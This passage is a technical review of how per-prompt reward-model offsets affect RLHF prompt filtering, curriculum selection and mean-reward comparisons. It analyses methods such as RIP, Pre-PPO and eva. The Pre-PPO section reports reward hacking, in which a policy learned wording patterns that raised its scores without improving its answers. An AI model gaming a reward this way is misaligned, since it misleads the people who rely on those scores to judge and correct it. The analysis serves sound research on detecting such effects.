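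Rewriting an instruction makes its scores harder to interpret, because the new instruction is a new prompt with its own offset. The average lowest reward rose from 0.100 to 0.114 after refinement. Part of that rise may come from better responses, and part from wording that leads ArmoRM to give higher scores to responses of the same quality. Some instructions will also pass on a later attempt by chance, without having improved, because the loop draws new responses each time.

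Selecting an instruction by mistake does less harm here than in RIP. An instruction with a low offset is rewritten and stays in the data set, and the offset cancels in training because each pair compares two responses to the same instruction. The main risk is that the rewrite changes the task. In a human check of 60 rewritten instructions, annotators judged that 8.3% had a substantially different goal from the original. One original instruction asked how to chop vegetables with a corkscrew, and the rewrite asked how to chop them safely with a knife.

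#### The sensitivity test

Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment with thresholds of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13 and 0.15, using both DPO and SimPO, a related training method. At most of these thresholds, the trained model had a higher AlpacaEval win rate than one trained on the original instructions. DPO did best at about 0.13 and still did well at 0.15, while SimPO got worse at the higher thresholds. They suggest that rewriting too many instructions makes the responses less diverse.

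This shows that the method does not depend on one lucky threshold, at least for this reward model and data set, but not that the threshold selects the right instructions. Results would also be stable if rewriting helped most instructions. Another of their experiments, in which GPT-4o rewrote every instruction once with the same seven criteria and no threshold, suggests that rewriting does help most of them.

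| Training data, Llama 3 8B with DPO | MT-Bench win rate | Evol-Instruct win rate | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 39.7 | 33.3 | 11.90 |
| Rewritten if lowest reward is under 0.13, up to three times | 47.8 | 35.8 | 18.78 |
| All rewritten once | 47.5 | 41.7 | 19.54 |

Rewriting everything once did at least as well as selecting by score, except on MT-Bench, where selecting by score was 0.3 points better. The threshold saves money on API calls, but these results do not show that the threshold improves the model.

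It is also unclear how much rewriting this method avoids. The paper places 0.13 at about the top 30% of the initial reward distribution, and elsewhere says that this threshold leads to rewriting about 30% of the instructions. If 70% of responses score below 0.13, and the two responses to each instruction are equally likely to do so, then at least 70% of instructions must have a response below 0.13. The average lowest reward of 0.100 also suggests that most instructions fell below the threshold.

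#### The 30-item human check

To test whether people agree with the selection, Lee and colleagues took 15 instructions the threshold had selected and 15 it had not. Three annotators judged each instruction after reading both responses. The majority agreed with the threshold on 23 of the 30 instructions (76.7%), where guessing would give about half. With so few instructions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 59% to 88%, and a breakdown by topic would be unreliable.

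The annotators' guidelines also limit what the agreement shows, because annotators had to conclude that an instruction has issues if either response gets a low score. The check therefore mostly measures whether people and ArmoRM agree that a response is bad. Both would mark a clear but difficult question with one wrong answer as needing refinement. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* instead treats low rewards as a sign of difficulty, and the next section covers its approach to such prompts.

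### How much of the gain comes from the mix of prompts

The main argument for these filters is that they worked. RIP raised all three benchmark results for both policies, and a developer who wants a better model may not care why. But the reason for the gain matters to anyone reusing the filter on other data, because a gain from removing bad prompts should carry over more reliably than one from a topic mix that happens to suit the benchmarks.

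RIP lowered the share of low-quality prompts in WildChat. GPT-4 and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model both rated 22.9% of the original prompts as low quality. That share fell to 17.7% after filtering by the gap alone, 10.4% after filtering by the lowest reward alone, and 8.9% after the full filter. Many of the rejected prompts were fragments of film scripts or stories that contained no request.

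But low quality cannot account for most of what RIP removed. If these percentages hold for all 20,000 prompts, about 4,200 of the 15,500 removed prompts were low quality. Another 12.3% of the original prompts were potentially unsafe, and RIP removed all of them because refusals are short and score low. Even if the two groups do not overlap, at least 8,800 of the removed prompts were in neither. The judges missed some bad prompts, as Yu and colleagues note, but probably not thousands.

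Some of these removals changed the mix of tasks for reasons unrelated to quality. RIP removed most of a cluster of 646 prompts that asked for a very short reply to a message, largely because the replies were short. The gap measure removed many programming and software questions, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that prompts with wide gaps are "not necessarily low-quality". Taking the gap cancels the offset, but the usual size of the gap can still differ between topics, so this measure can also shift the mix.

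The WildBench results by type of task are evidence against the mix of topics being the main cause. Compared with training on all the prompts, RIP gained 4.9 points on creative tasks, 4.6 on planning and reasoning, 4.4 on mathematics and data analysis, 4.3 on coding and 1.6 on information seeking. If RIP had only shifted training towards some topics, one would expect scores on others to fall, but none did.

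Yu and colleagues also kept the mix of prompts unchanged in one comparison, training on all 20,000 but choosing the rejected response from the bottom quarter of the scores instead of using the lowest-scoring one. Arena-Hard rose by 2.8 points and WildBench by 3.0, more than half of RIP's gains on each. AlpacaEval did not improve (48.2 against 48.4). Filtering by a language model's direct judgement of each prompt kept 4,299 prompts. This raised Arena-Hard by 4.1 points and WildBench by 1.8, but lowered AlpacaEval by 2.9.

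RIP's gain was largest on AlpacaEval, and neither better pairs nor better prompts, as rated by a direct judge, reproduced it there. AlpacaEval is therefore the benchmark where an effect of the mix is most likely. The HelpSteer2 result is consistent with this, since a filter that only kept prompts with long rejected responses gave the same gain there. These results don't prove that the mix caused the gain, because RIP also uses information about how well this particular policy handles a prompt, which a judge reading only the prompt does not have.

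Single training runs are also noisy enough to make differences of a few points unreliable. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues generated 20,000 synthetic prompts from the ones RIP had kept, then filtered them again with the thresholds for length and lowest reward, which removed only 6%. AlpacaEval rose from 53.6 to 60.2, while Arena-Hard fell from 43.7 to 42.1 and WildBench from 44.8 to 42.5. Removing so few prompts should not normally have such large and opposite effects.

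Results on other data are worse. Lee and colleagues used RIP as a baseline on 32,000 UltraFeedback instructions, and the model trained on the filtered set did worse on all three benchmarks than one trained on the unfiltered set, scoring 8.63 against 11.90 on AlpacaEval. They were testing a rival method and may not have tuned RIP carefully, and their policy started from a weaker model. UltraFeedback may also contain fewer meaningless prompts than raw chat logs, in which case filtering would help less and discard more useful data.

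A direct test would apply RIP's lowest-reward rule to the same prompts twice, once with a single threshold for all prompts and once with a separate threshold for each topic, keeping the same number of prompts each time. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues had the 160,000 generated instructions, the scores and the categories needed to run this test, but they report only the version that balances the topics.

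## Training on the prompts that score lowest

RIP discards prompts whose responses score low, on the view that something is wrong with the prompt. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Seed, ByteDance's AI research group, instead searched a large pool for the prompts with the lowest scores and trained on those. They describe this method, Pre-PPO, in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

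### Five million new prompts and no gain

Shen and colleagues started with one million training prompts and collected five million more, mostly from open sources, covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and creative writing. They used PPO to train a policy with about 25 billion parameters on all six million. It scored 37.7 on their in-house test set, the same as the policy trained on the original million. Performance peaked at about step 3,500 and then declined.

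About 90% of the rewards on the new prompts were above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 means that the reward model rated the policy's response and a reference answer as equally good. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that a substantial portion of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references. The policy had learned patterns of wording that raised the score without improving the answer, and this reward hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores.

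Another of their findings makes the 90% hard to believe. They report that a response from a policy trained with RLHF is only about as good as the best of five from the policy before reinforcement learning. For most tasks, the references were the best of several responses from that earlier policy, so accurate scores should have been centred near 0.5.

They therefore kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, about 500,000, after normalising scores within each task domain. They added these to the original million and trained again. They reasoned that low-scoring prompts are less susceptible to reward hacking and, because they are harder, give the policy more to learn. To save computation, they chose the prompts with the 25-billion-parameter model and reused the selection for a model of about 150 billion parameters.

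### A score relative to a reference

The score comes from a generative reward model, a language model that reads two responses to the same prompt and predicts how they compare. It does not score each response separately, so it has no prompt offset. With a Bradley–Terry model, the offset would have cancelled in the comparison.

The pipeline does use a Bradley–Terry model for one step. For prompts without a known answer, the model picks the reference from several responses that the policy generated before reinforcement learning. Here too, the model only compares responses to the same prompt.

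The strength of the reference still varies between prompts, so a low score can come from a weak response or a strong reference. This affects a shared cut-off much as an offset would. Reasoning tasks use a ground-truth answer as the reference, while other tasks use the best of several sampled answers. If quality had a common scale and the judge followed the Bradley–Terry formula, a response of quality 1.0 would score 0.27 against a reference of quality 2.0 and 0.62 against a reference of quality 0.5.

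The same score can also mean different things in different domains. A story can be better than the reference story, but a response to a maths problem cannot be more correct than a correct reference answer, so a score well above 0.5 on a maths problem must reflect something else, such as a fuller explanation or reward hacking.

### Normalising within each domain

Shen and colleagues give normalisation a single sentence. They say that scores "exhibit distinct distributions across different task domains", but they don't give the formula. A common choice would be

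z(x) = (score of x − mean score in its domain) / (standard deviation in its domain)

Suppose half of the prompts are maths, with a mean score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and half are creative writing, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If scores follow bell curves, the lowest 10% of raw scores would almost all come from maths prompts. If scores were normalised within each category, the lowest 10% would be half maths and half creative writing.

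But normalisation has a drawback in this example. The lowest tenth of the maths prompts all score below about 0.41, while the lowest tenth of the creative writing prompts includes scores up to about 0.67, so most of the latter still score above parity with the reference. If high scores are a sign of reward hacking, the developers would have wanted to remove many of these creative writing prompts.

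Shen and colleagues did not train a policy on the 10% of prompts with the lowest raw scores, so no experiment isolates the effect of normalisation. They also don't report the mix of domains before and after selection. They say that the final method used roughly as many maths and coding prompts as the run on all six million prompts. But if normalisation kept a tenth of every domain, the selected pool would contain far fewer maths and coding prompts than the full set. Perhaps they counted the prompts that the policy saw during training, or perhaps the selection did not treat all domains alike.

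### What the selection added

The main experiments combine Pre-PPO with a change in the order of training. The policy trains only on coding prompts at first, then on coding and maths, and finally on the full mix. Coding rewards come from automatic verifiers such as unit tests, which are harder to hack than a learned judge. The baseline is PPO on the original million prompts. The second test set shares some prompts with the first, but its new prompts are harder.

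| Policy | Test set | Baseline | Pre-PPO and new training order | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 25 billion parameters | first | 37.7 | 38.8 | 1.1 |
| about 25 billion parameters | second, harder | 23.9 | 25.1 | 1.2 |
| about 150 billion parameters | first | 49.7 | 50.8 | 1.1 |
| about 150 billion parameters | second, harder | 34.0 | 35.4 | 1.4 |

The gains are small but consistent. Shen and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 100 steps on the first test set and reported the best one, which inflates both the baseline's and the new method's scores on that set.

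Human evaluators also preferred the larger model trained with the new method, which scored 67.6 overall against 64.4 for the baseline (p = 0.01). Of the five skills evaluated, only science and mathematics improved significantly, from 76.7 to 80.6 (p = 0.04). Coding rose by a similar amount, from 67.2 to 71.0, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and annotators noticed more problems with how code was displayed.

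An ablation on the larger model separates the two changes. These are scores on the harder test set:

| Training | Overall | Science and maths | Coding | Out-of-distribution tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34.0 | 28.0 | 48.5 | 35.0 |
| Pre-PPO | 35.1 | 30.8 | 49.5 | 37.9 |
| Pre-PPO and new training order | 35.4 | 31.9 | 50.7 | 37.1 |

Prompt selection accounts for 1.1 of the 1.4 points. The new order of training added about a point each in science and coding but little overall. (Some of the gains the paper lists don't match the differences between its scores. For science and maths, it gives 2.5 points instead of 2.8.) On the smaller model, the policy trained with Pre-PPO did about as well as the baseline for the first 2,000 steps, then kept improving until step 4,000 while the baseline levelled off. One would expect this if the selected prompts are harder to hack.

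When Shen and colleagues kept the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of the lowest 10%, performance dropped noticeably. They conclude that good training prompts are scarce. That is plausible, but they did not test random samples of the same sizes, so the ablation cannot separate the effect of choosing low-scoring prompts from the effect of adding fewer prompts.

### Hard prompts or bad prompts

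Pre-PPO treats low-scoring prompts as hard and useful, while filtering by lowest reward treats them as bad. Both methods improved their policies, so a training gain alone doesn't show which interpretation is right.

RIP and Pre-PPO can both work because they use different scores. For example, some WildChat prompts are script fragments that contain no request. All the responses to such a fragment are poor, so its lowest reward is low and RIP removes it. Under Pre-PPO, the reference response would also be poor, so the policy's response should score about 0.5. Scoring against a reference therefore makes Pre-PPO less likely to select bad prompts, but the protection is only partial because a raw score of 0.5 was already near the bottom tenth of the pool.

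Pre-PPO can also select prompts with faulty ground-truth references. If the reference answer to a maths problem is wrong, every correct response will score low, and Pre-PPO will choose the problem as a hard one. Shen and colleagues describe inspecting the high-scoring responses by hand but not the low-scoring ones, so it is unclear how many of their half a million prompts have faulty references. Having people check a few hundred prompts would take little work and give an estimate.

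One result from the Pre-PPO experiments suggests that the benefit came mostly from removing prompts with hacked rewards, not from finding hard ones. The researchers measured how much five responses to each prompt differed in wording. In maths and logic, responses to the prompts that Pre-PPO excluded tended to differ only in small details. In creative writing and role-play, where the judge had no ground truth, the responses to excluded prompts differed widely. Putting the excluded maths and logic prompts back improved overall performance slightly, so high-scoring prompts did no harm where rewards were reliable, and the benefit does not seem to have come from difficulty. Where rewards were unreliable, a high score probably indicated reward hacking, and the selection helped by removing it.

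Testing prompts with a stronger policy would help separate hard prompts from badly worded ones. A more capable model should give better responses to a hard but clear question, but any model should respond poorly to a question with missing information. Shen and colleagues scored the new prompts with both of their models and found about 90% above 0.5 each time, but they don't report whether the same prompts scored low for both. The prompts they selected with the smaller model did help the larger one. This fits poorly with the idea that Pre-PPO finds prompts at the edge of a particular policy's ability, since many prompts that are hard for a 25-billion-parameter model should be easier for a 150-billion-parameter one.

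Another test is to rewrite low-scoring prompts without changing the task and see whether their scores rise. Lee and colleagues' refinement method does this. Scores rose, and most rewrites kept the original task. A separate measure of how difficult the instructions are to follow also rose slightly, so the higher scores did not come simply from easier tasks. This supports the view that wording was part of the problem.

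But their data also contain evidence against the view that unclear wording is the main cause of low rewards. For each instruction, they compared the rise in its lowest reward with its improvement on each of the seven quality criteria. The correlations ranged from about −0.01 for completeness to 0.09 for safety, with clarity and answerability at 0.08, so improvement on any one criterion explains less than 1% of the variation in how much the lowest reward rose. The lower of two sampled scores is a noisy measure, which weakens any correlation, but the correlations would probably be stronger if unclear wording were the main cause.

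Researchers who agree that low-scoring prompts are hard still disagree about whether to train on them. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, which treats prompts with a low mean reward as hard, found that removing some of the hardest ones improved the policy. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gao and colleagues that filters out overly difficult examples because they hinder DPO. The training method may explain part of the disagreement. DPO learns from a fixed pair of responses, so if both responses to a hard prompt are wrong, it learns to prefer one wrong answer to another. PPO keeps sampling new responses, which gives it more chances to find a good one.

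The most direct experiment would use human ratings of the prompts alone to divide the low-scoring prompts into clear and unclear groups, then train a separate policy on each. If low scores identify useful hard prompts, the clear group should give most of the gain, and the unclear group should add little or do harm. None of these papers reports this experiment.

### Choosing prompts by the gap between responses

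A curriculum can also rank prompts by how much the scores of their responses differ, which avoids score levels altogether. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, call their version eva. The policy writes six responses to each prompt and ArmoRM scores them. With DPO, the weight of a prompt is

weight(x) = highest score − lowest score

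They draw a quarter of the prompts with probability proportional to this weight and have a language model rewrite them into new, mostly harder prompts. The next round of training uses 80% new prompts and 20% original ones. A wide gap is meant to identify prompts on which the policy can do well but often doesn't.

Ye and colleagues compared several weights using Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The first row of the table shows results for the policy before the extra round of training.

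| Prompts that get more weight | Offset cancels? | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no extra round) | | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| All equally | yes | 57.5 | 53.4 |
| Wide gap between best and worst | yes | 60.1 | 55.4 |
| Wide gap between best and average | yes | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| Narrow gap between best and worst | yes | 52.3 | 53.8 |
| High variance | yes | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| High average score | no | 58.5 | 55.0 |
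| Low average score | no | 56.7 | 55.0 |

Weighting by the gap gave the best results, but the differences are small. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about two points. The results for high and low averages are too close to equal weighting to show whether low-scoring prompts are more or less useful than others. With DPO, training on 10,000 additional human-written prompts without any selection scored 59.8 on Arena-Hard, nearly as high as eva. With SimPO, the difference was much larger, with eva at 60.7 and the additional human prompts at 54.6.

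Weights based on the average depend on where the reward model puts zero. For example, two prompts with average scores of 0.10 and 0.15 get 40% and 60% of the weight between them, but adding 1 to every score changes this to 49% and 51%. Negative averages would make the weights meaningless. The gap has neither problem, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

#### Why scale still matters

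The gap does depend on the scale of the scores. Suppose the reward model stretches the scores for prompt x by a factor s(x) as well as shifting them:

r′(x, y) = s(x) · r(x, y) + c(x)

The offset c(x) disappears from the gap, but the gap becomes s(x) times as wide, and the variance s(x)² times as large.

In the four-prompt batch from the section on rejection sampling, the gaps are 0.6 for A and B, 1.0 for C and 1.1 for D, so eva would give A 18% of the weight regardless of the offsets. If the reward model tripled the spread of A's scores, A's share would rise to 40%. With variance as the weight, it would rise from 12% to 56%. Variance is therefore more sensitive to differences in scale, which may be one reason it did worse than the gap.

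Bradley–Terry training constrains the scale of a prompt's scores, though not their offset. A wider gap between two scores corresponds to more predicted agreement among annotators, so stretching the scores for one prompt changes the loss. But agreement depends on more than the difference in quality. Annotators nearly always prefer a correct answer to an arithmetic problem over a wrong one, so the reward model learns a wide gap. It may learn a narrower gap between two poems that differ just as much in merit, because annotators' tastes vary. ArmoRM learned from ratings, so its scale depends on how widely raters spread their ratings, which may also vary between tasks.

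A curriculum based on gaps could therefore drift towards tasks with clear right answers. Over eva's rounds, the mix of prompts shifted towards maths and coding. Ye and colleagues see this as a sign of a meaningful curriculum, and the policy's MT-Bench ratings for maths, coding and reasoning improved. However, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, stayed at about 24%. The shift could reflect real room for improvement, a wider spread of reward scores on these tasks, or the rewriting step, which often produces prompts that ask for extra reasoning. Dividing each gap by the typical gap in its domain would remove differences in scale between domains, but Ye and colleagues did not test this.

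Ye and colleagues explain the poor result with variance by saying that it measures something different from the gap, since the two are only weakly correlated across prompts. The weak correlation is odd because, for six scores, the standard deviation always lies between about 0.3 and 0.55 times the gap, so the two should rank prompts similarly if both come from the same responses. Ye and colleagues also found a disadvantage for high-variance prompts, whereas *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* found a small advantage.

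Selecting only the widest gaps can also hurt performance. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) scores responses against a list of requirements for each instruction and discards the response pairs with the smallest score differences. When the filter removed 20% or 40% of the pairs, two ways of measuring the difference gave similar results. When it removed 90%, performance fell sharply on both benchmarks, which suggests that training needs some pairs whose responses are close in quality. This is less of a problem for Eva, which samples prompts in proportion to their gaps and so keeps some with narrow gaps. Eva scored 60.1 on Arena-Hard with sampling and 59.5 when it took only the prompts with the widest gaps.

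## Mean reward as a measure of a model

Developers also compare policies by mean reward and treat the one with the higher mean as better. Prompt offsets do much less harm here than in filtering, as long as every policy answers the same prompts.

### What cancels when policies answer the same prompts

Suppose policies A and B answer the same n prompts. Write u_A(x) and u_B(x) for the average quality of their responses to prompt x. Leaving aside the reward model's errors about individual responses, the mean rewards are

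M_A = (1/n) Σ [u_A(x) + c(x)]

M_B = (1/n) Σ [u_B(x) + c(x)]

Each offset appears once in each sum, so the difference contains none of them:

M_B − M_A = (1/n) Σ [u_B(x) − u_A(x)]

Using the same prompts for both policies also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, and half of their variance comes from differences between prompts that affect both policies equally. If each policy answers its own random sample of 300 prompts, the difference in mean reward has a standard error of about 0.082. If both answer the same 300 prompts, the standard error is about 0.058. Matching that with separate samples would take 600 prompts per policy.

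Other figures that developers calculate from the same scores still include the offsets. The mean reward of one policy is its average quality plus the average offset, so a value of 1.5 has no meaning by itself. A percentage gain has the same problem because its denominator is a mean reward. An improvement from 1.0 to 1.5 is 50%, but it would be 5% if the reward model added 9 to every score.

The share of responses above a reward threshold also depends on the offsets. Suppose A's responses average 0.5 in quality on every prompt and B's average 1.0, scores on each prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1. With no offsets, 31% of A's responses pass and 50% of B's. If half of the prompts have an offset of +2 and the other half −1, 50% of A's responses pass and 57% of B's, so B's advantage shrinks from 19 points to 7.

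In that example B still comes out ahead because it is better on every prompt. When each policy is better on some prompts, the threshold can favour the policy that is worse on average. Suppose A's average quality is 1.0 on coding prompts and 0 on history prompts, while B's is 0.5 and 1.0. If history prompts have an offset of +3 and coding prompts have none, almost every history response passes whichever policy wrote it. With equal numbers of coding and history prompts, A has a pass rate of 74% and B has 65%, although B's average quality is higher.

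Mean rewards can't be compared between topics for a similar reason. A policy with a mean reward of 2.5 on one topic and −0.5 on another may be equally good at both.

### When the prompt sets differ

Suppose a reward model adds 2 to its scores on short prompts and subtracts 1 on long prompts, and that language model B scores 0.5 higher than language model A on every prompt. One team tests A on a set with 80% short prompts, and another tests B on a set with 20% short prompts.

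| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality on every prompt | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Score on short prompts | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Score on long prompts | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Short prompts in its test set | 80% | 20% |
| Mean reward | 1.9 | 0.6 |

B has the higher score on both kinds of prompt, yet its mean reward is 1.3 points lower. If p_A and p_B are the shares of short prompts, the difference in mean reward is

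M_B − M_A = (difference in quality) + (p_B − p_A) · (short offset − long offset)

Here that is 0.5 + (0.2 − 0.8) · 3 = −1.3. With these two test sets, B would have the higher mean reward only if the offsets differed by less than about 0.83.

If the teams report scores by prompt type, a reader can correct the comparison by weighting the types equally in both averages. A then averages 1.0 and B averages 1.5, which recovers the true difference. This corrects only for the types the teams recorded. If the long prompts are mostly contracts in one test set and mostly stories in the other, their offsets may still differ.

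When a training run starts with coding prompts and later adds other kinds, as Shen and colleagues' did, the average score of each training batch can jump at the switch even if the policy hasn't changed. Averaging scores over a fixed set of held-out prompts avoids this.

#### Earlier turns in a conversation

In a test with several turns, policies that start from the same question can still end up answering different prompts, so their scores are no longer paired. If each policy writes all the assistant's turns, the prompt for its last response includes its own earlier answers. The difference between the final scores of A and B then includes c(x_A) − c(x_B), where x_A and x_B are their last prompts.

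Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much earlier turns affect scores, using the multi-turn conversations in HelpSteer2's validation set. When they deleted the assistant's earlier answers, the final response's score changed by 0.28 to 0.60 standard deviations on average for sixteen of the seventeen models, and by 1.40 for DPA-Mistral-7B. When they kept only the user's last message, it changed by 0.57 to 1.08.

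These shifts probably overstate the problem for comparing two policies, because replacing one policy's answers with another's is a smaller change than deleting them. Some of the shift may also be justified, since a response that refers to an earlier answer makes less sense without it. Developers can restore the pairing by having every policy continue the same fixed conversation, but that tests how well a policy continues answers it did not write.

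### Ranking five policies on unequal prompt sets

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether differences in prompt sets change rankings in practice. Five open models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, three from Qwen3 and two from Llama 3.2, each answered the single-turn prompts in HelpSteer2's validation set. The four prompt mixes were the longer half of these prompts, the shorter half, and the two topic halves described earlier.

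The researchers randomly assigned one of the four mixes to each of the five policies. They did this twenty times, redrawing any assignment that gave all five the same mix. For each of twelve reward models, they ranked the policies by mean reward and compared this ranking with the one from the same reward model when every policy answered every prompt.

They also compared the rankings with that of a 70-billion-parameter language model that judged which of two responses to the same prompt was more helpful. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Five policies form ten pairs, so one reversed pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.8. The table shows seven of the reward models. "Centered" means the researchers subtracted a baseline for each prompt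 before averaging.

| Reward model | Rankings that changed, of 20 | Tau with the judge, raw scores | Tau with the judge, centered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 8 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 12 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 11 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 7 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 8 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
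| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Depending on the reward model, between 0 and 12 of the 20 rankings changed. Four of the twelve reward models kept the same ranking in every assignment. Unequal prompt sets can therefore change which policy looks best, but how often this happens depends heavily on the reward model.

Centering hardly helped. The largest gain in tau was 0.10, for DPA, equivalent to correcting half a reversed pair on average. The 95% interval for the gain included zero for every reward model. A second judge, a 24-billion-parameter model from a different family, ranked the five policies in the same order as the first, and centering raised agreement with it by at most 0.09.

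The gains are small partly because most of the disagreement with the judge came from reward models preferring different policies from the judge on the same prompts, which subtracting prompt baselines cannot fix. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B gave the same ranking every time, so its tau of 0.80 means that it always put one pair of policies in the opposite order to the judge. ArmoRM kept its full-coverage ranking in 12 of the 20 assignments, yet it disagreed with the judge on an average of three of the ten pairs. The judge is also imperfect, since it matched the order of the human helpfulness ratings on 78% of pairs.

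The mixes were also fairly mild. The longer and shorter halves differed by at most 0.39 standard deviations in mean score, and the topic halves by less. The ranking of two policies stays the same if one's advantage over the other exceeds that gap, and models that differ severalfold in size often differ in score by more than that. Two checkpoints from the same training run would be closer together and easier to rank in the wrong order.

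Some of the rankings may also have changed by chance rather than because of offsets, since each mix contains only part of the prompts and a smaller sample can reverse the order of two close policies. Scoring each policy on a random half of the prompts would show how many changes to expect from sample size alone, but the test doesn't include this comparison.

### How papers use mean reward

Mean reward was already part of the RLHF method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers add a constant to the reward model's scores so that responses written by human labellers average 0. A policy with a mean reward of 0.5 on the same prompts then scores half a point higher on average than the human-written responses. But adding the same constant to every score doesn't remove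 differences between prompts, so on a different set of prompts, 0 is no longer the average score of human-written responses.

They also used the reward score on a validation set to choose among versions of the model trained on human demonstrations. Each version answers the same prompts, so the offsets cancel when the versions are compared. Human preference ratings gave this choice some support. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, but further training still improved both the reward score and the human ratings.

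*Llama 2* makes a stronger claim, that researchers can use the reward as a "point-wise metric" even though they trained the reward model on pairs of responses. Meta's researchers collected responses to a test set of prompts, had three annotators rate each response from 1 to 7, and plotted the average reward score at each rating. Higher-rated responses had higher average scores on both the helpfulness and the safety prompts.

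The plot is evidence that the scores carry information about quality across prompts, but there could still be large offsets between prompts. If each rating level includes responses to many prompts, high and low offsets average out and the curve rises smoothly. This would happen even if a typical response to a tax question scored three points below an equally good response to a cooking question, as long as both kinds of prompt appeared at every rating. The result therefore supports averaging scores over a large fixed mix of prompts more than it supports relying on the score of a single response. Plotting a separate curve for each topic would test more directly whether scores are comparable across topics.

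The same appendix shows another way training affects the meaning of an average. When the researchers added a loss term that encourages wider score gaps for pairs with a strong preference, the scores split into two clusters. Mean reward then mostly measures the share of responses in the upper cluster and barely reflects improvements within a cluster.

#### Two reward models, two scales

*Aligning to What?* (2025), a study of what RLHF changes in a model, trains versions of Llama 3 with DPO on different data sets. It then uses ArmoRM and another reward model, OffsetBias, to score 1,000 responses to prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

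| Training data | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline DPO | 0.071 | −6.324 |
| PKU safety data | 0.067 | −6.706 |
| OLMo data | 0.069 | −6.576 |
| Generated dialect data | 0.067 | −6.565 |
| Dialect data mixed with HH-RLHF | 0.068 | −6.537 |

The differences between scores within each column are informative, but the baseline policy's scores of 0.071 and −6.324 don't by themselves show whether it is adequate or terrible. Under both reward models, the baseline ranks first and the policy trained on PKU data ranks last or joint last, but the order in between differs.

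The study concludes that changing the data set has minimal impact on rewards, but this is hard to judge without knowing how much scores typically vary. The best and worst scores in the first column differ by 0.004. If that column holds the ArmoRM scores, as its scale suggests, this difference is close to the largest gain Yu and colleagues found when they compared prompt filters by mean ArmoRM score. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the scores would help readers judge its size.

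*RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025) reports mean reward on four subsets of a helpfulness and harmlessness test, then averages them. It scores every method on the same subsets with the same weights, so offsets cancel in comparisons between methods, both on a single subset and on the overall average. They do not cancel between one method's harmlessness and helpfulness scores, so a lower harmlessness score would not show that the method is worse at harmlessness than at helpfulness.

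#### Mean reward as a main result in 2026

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, use mean reward as their main measure. They steer a language model while it writes, without changing its weights. A known method for this, ARGS, uses a reward model to influence the choice of each next token. Their own method, SRS, samples ten responses to the prompt from the unsteered model, uses their scores to set a threshold for that prompt, and replaces each score with

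shaped score = B · σ(α · (r(x, y) − threshold for x))

where B is an upper limit and α controls how sharply scores change near the threshold. Adding an offset to every score for a prompt raises its threshold by the same amount, so the shaped score doesn't change. A simpler alternative that they tested caps every score at the same B for all prompts, which lacks this property. If a prompt's offset lifts every response above the cap, the reward model gives no guidance on that prompt.

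They evaluated SRS in four settings, with Qwen3-8B or Llama 3 8B as the policy and prompts from HH-RLHF or from SHP, a collection of Reddit posts and replies. Each policy had its own Skywork reward model. The last column gives the share of 300 prompts on which GPT-4 rated the SRS response at least as good as the ARGS response.

| Policy and prompts | No steering | ARGS | SRS | Gain of SRS over ARGS | SRS wins or ties |
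|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 66.7% |
| Qwen, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 0.14 | 75.3% |
| Llama, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 | 0.17 | 59.3% |
| Llama, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 | 0.32 | 66.7% |

The comparison along each row is sound if every method answered the same prompts. The shared data set makes this likely, but the main text doesn't state it or give the number of prompts used for the reward averages. Comparisons between rows are less reliable. The unsteered Llama model scores −0.24 and the unsteered Qwen model 2.76 on the same kind of prompt, but different reward models produced those scores. Llama's rise from −0.24 on HH-RLHF to 1.62 on SHP comes from one reward model, but it could reflect either better answers to Reddit posts or higher offsets for them.

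Percentages would be especially misleading here, because the gain over the unsteered Llama model on HH-RLHF has a negative denominator.

For both Qwen and Llama, the larger gain in reward comes with a larger share of wins and ties in GPT-4's judgements. This pattern holds only among rows with the same reward model. Llama's gain of 0.32 comes with a lower share than Qwen's gain of 0.14, probably in part because the two reward models use different scales. Four settings are too few to establish the pattern.

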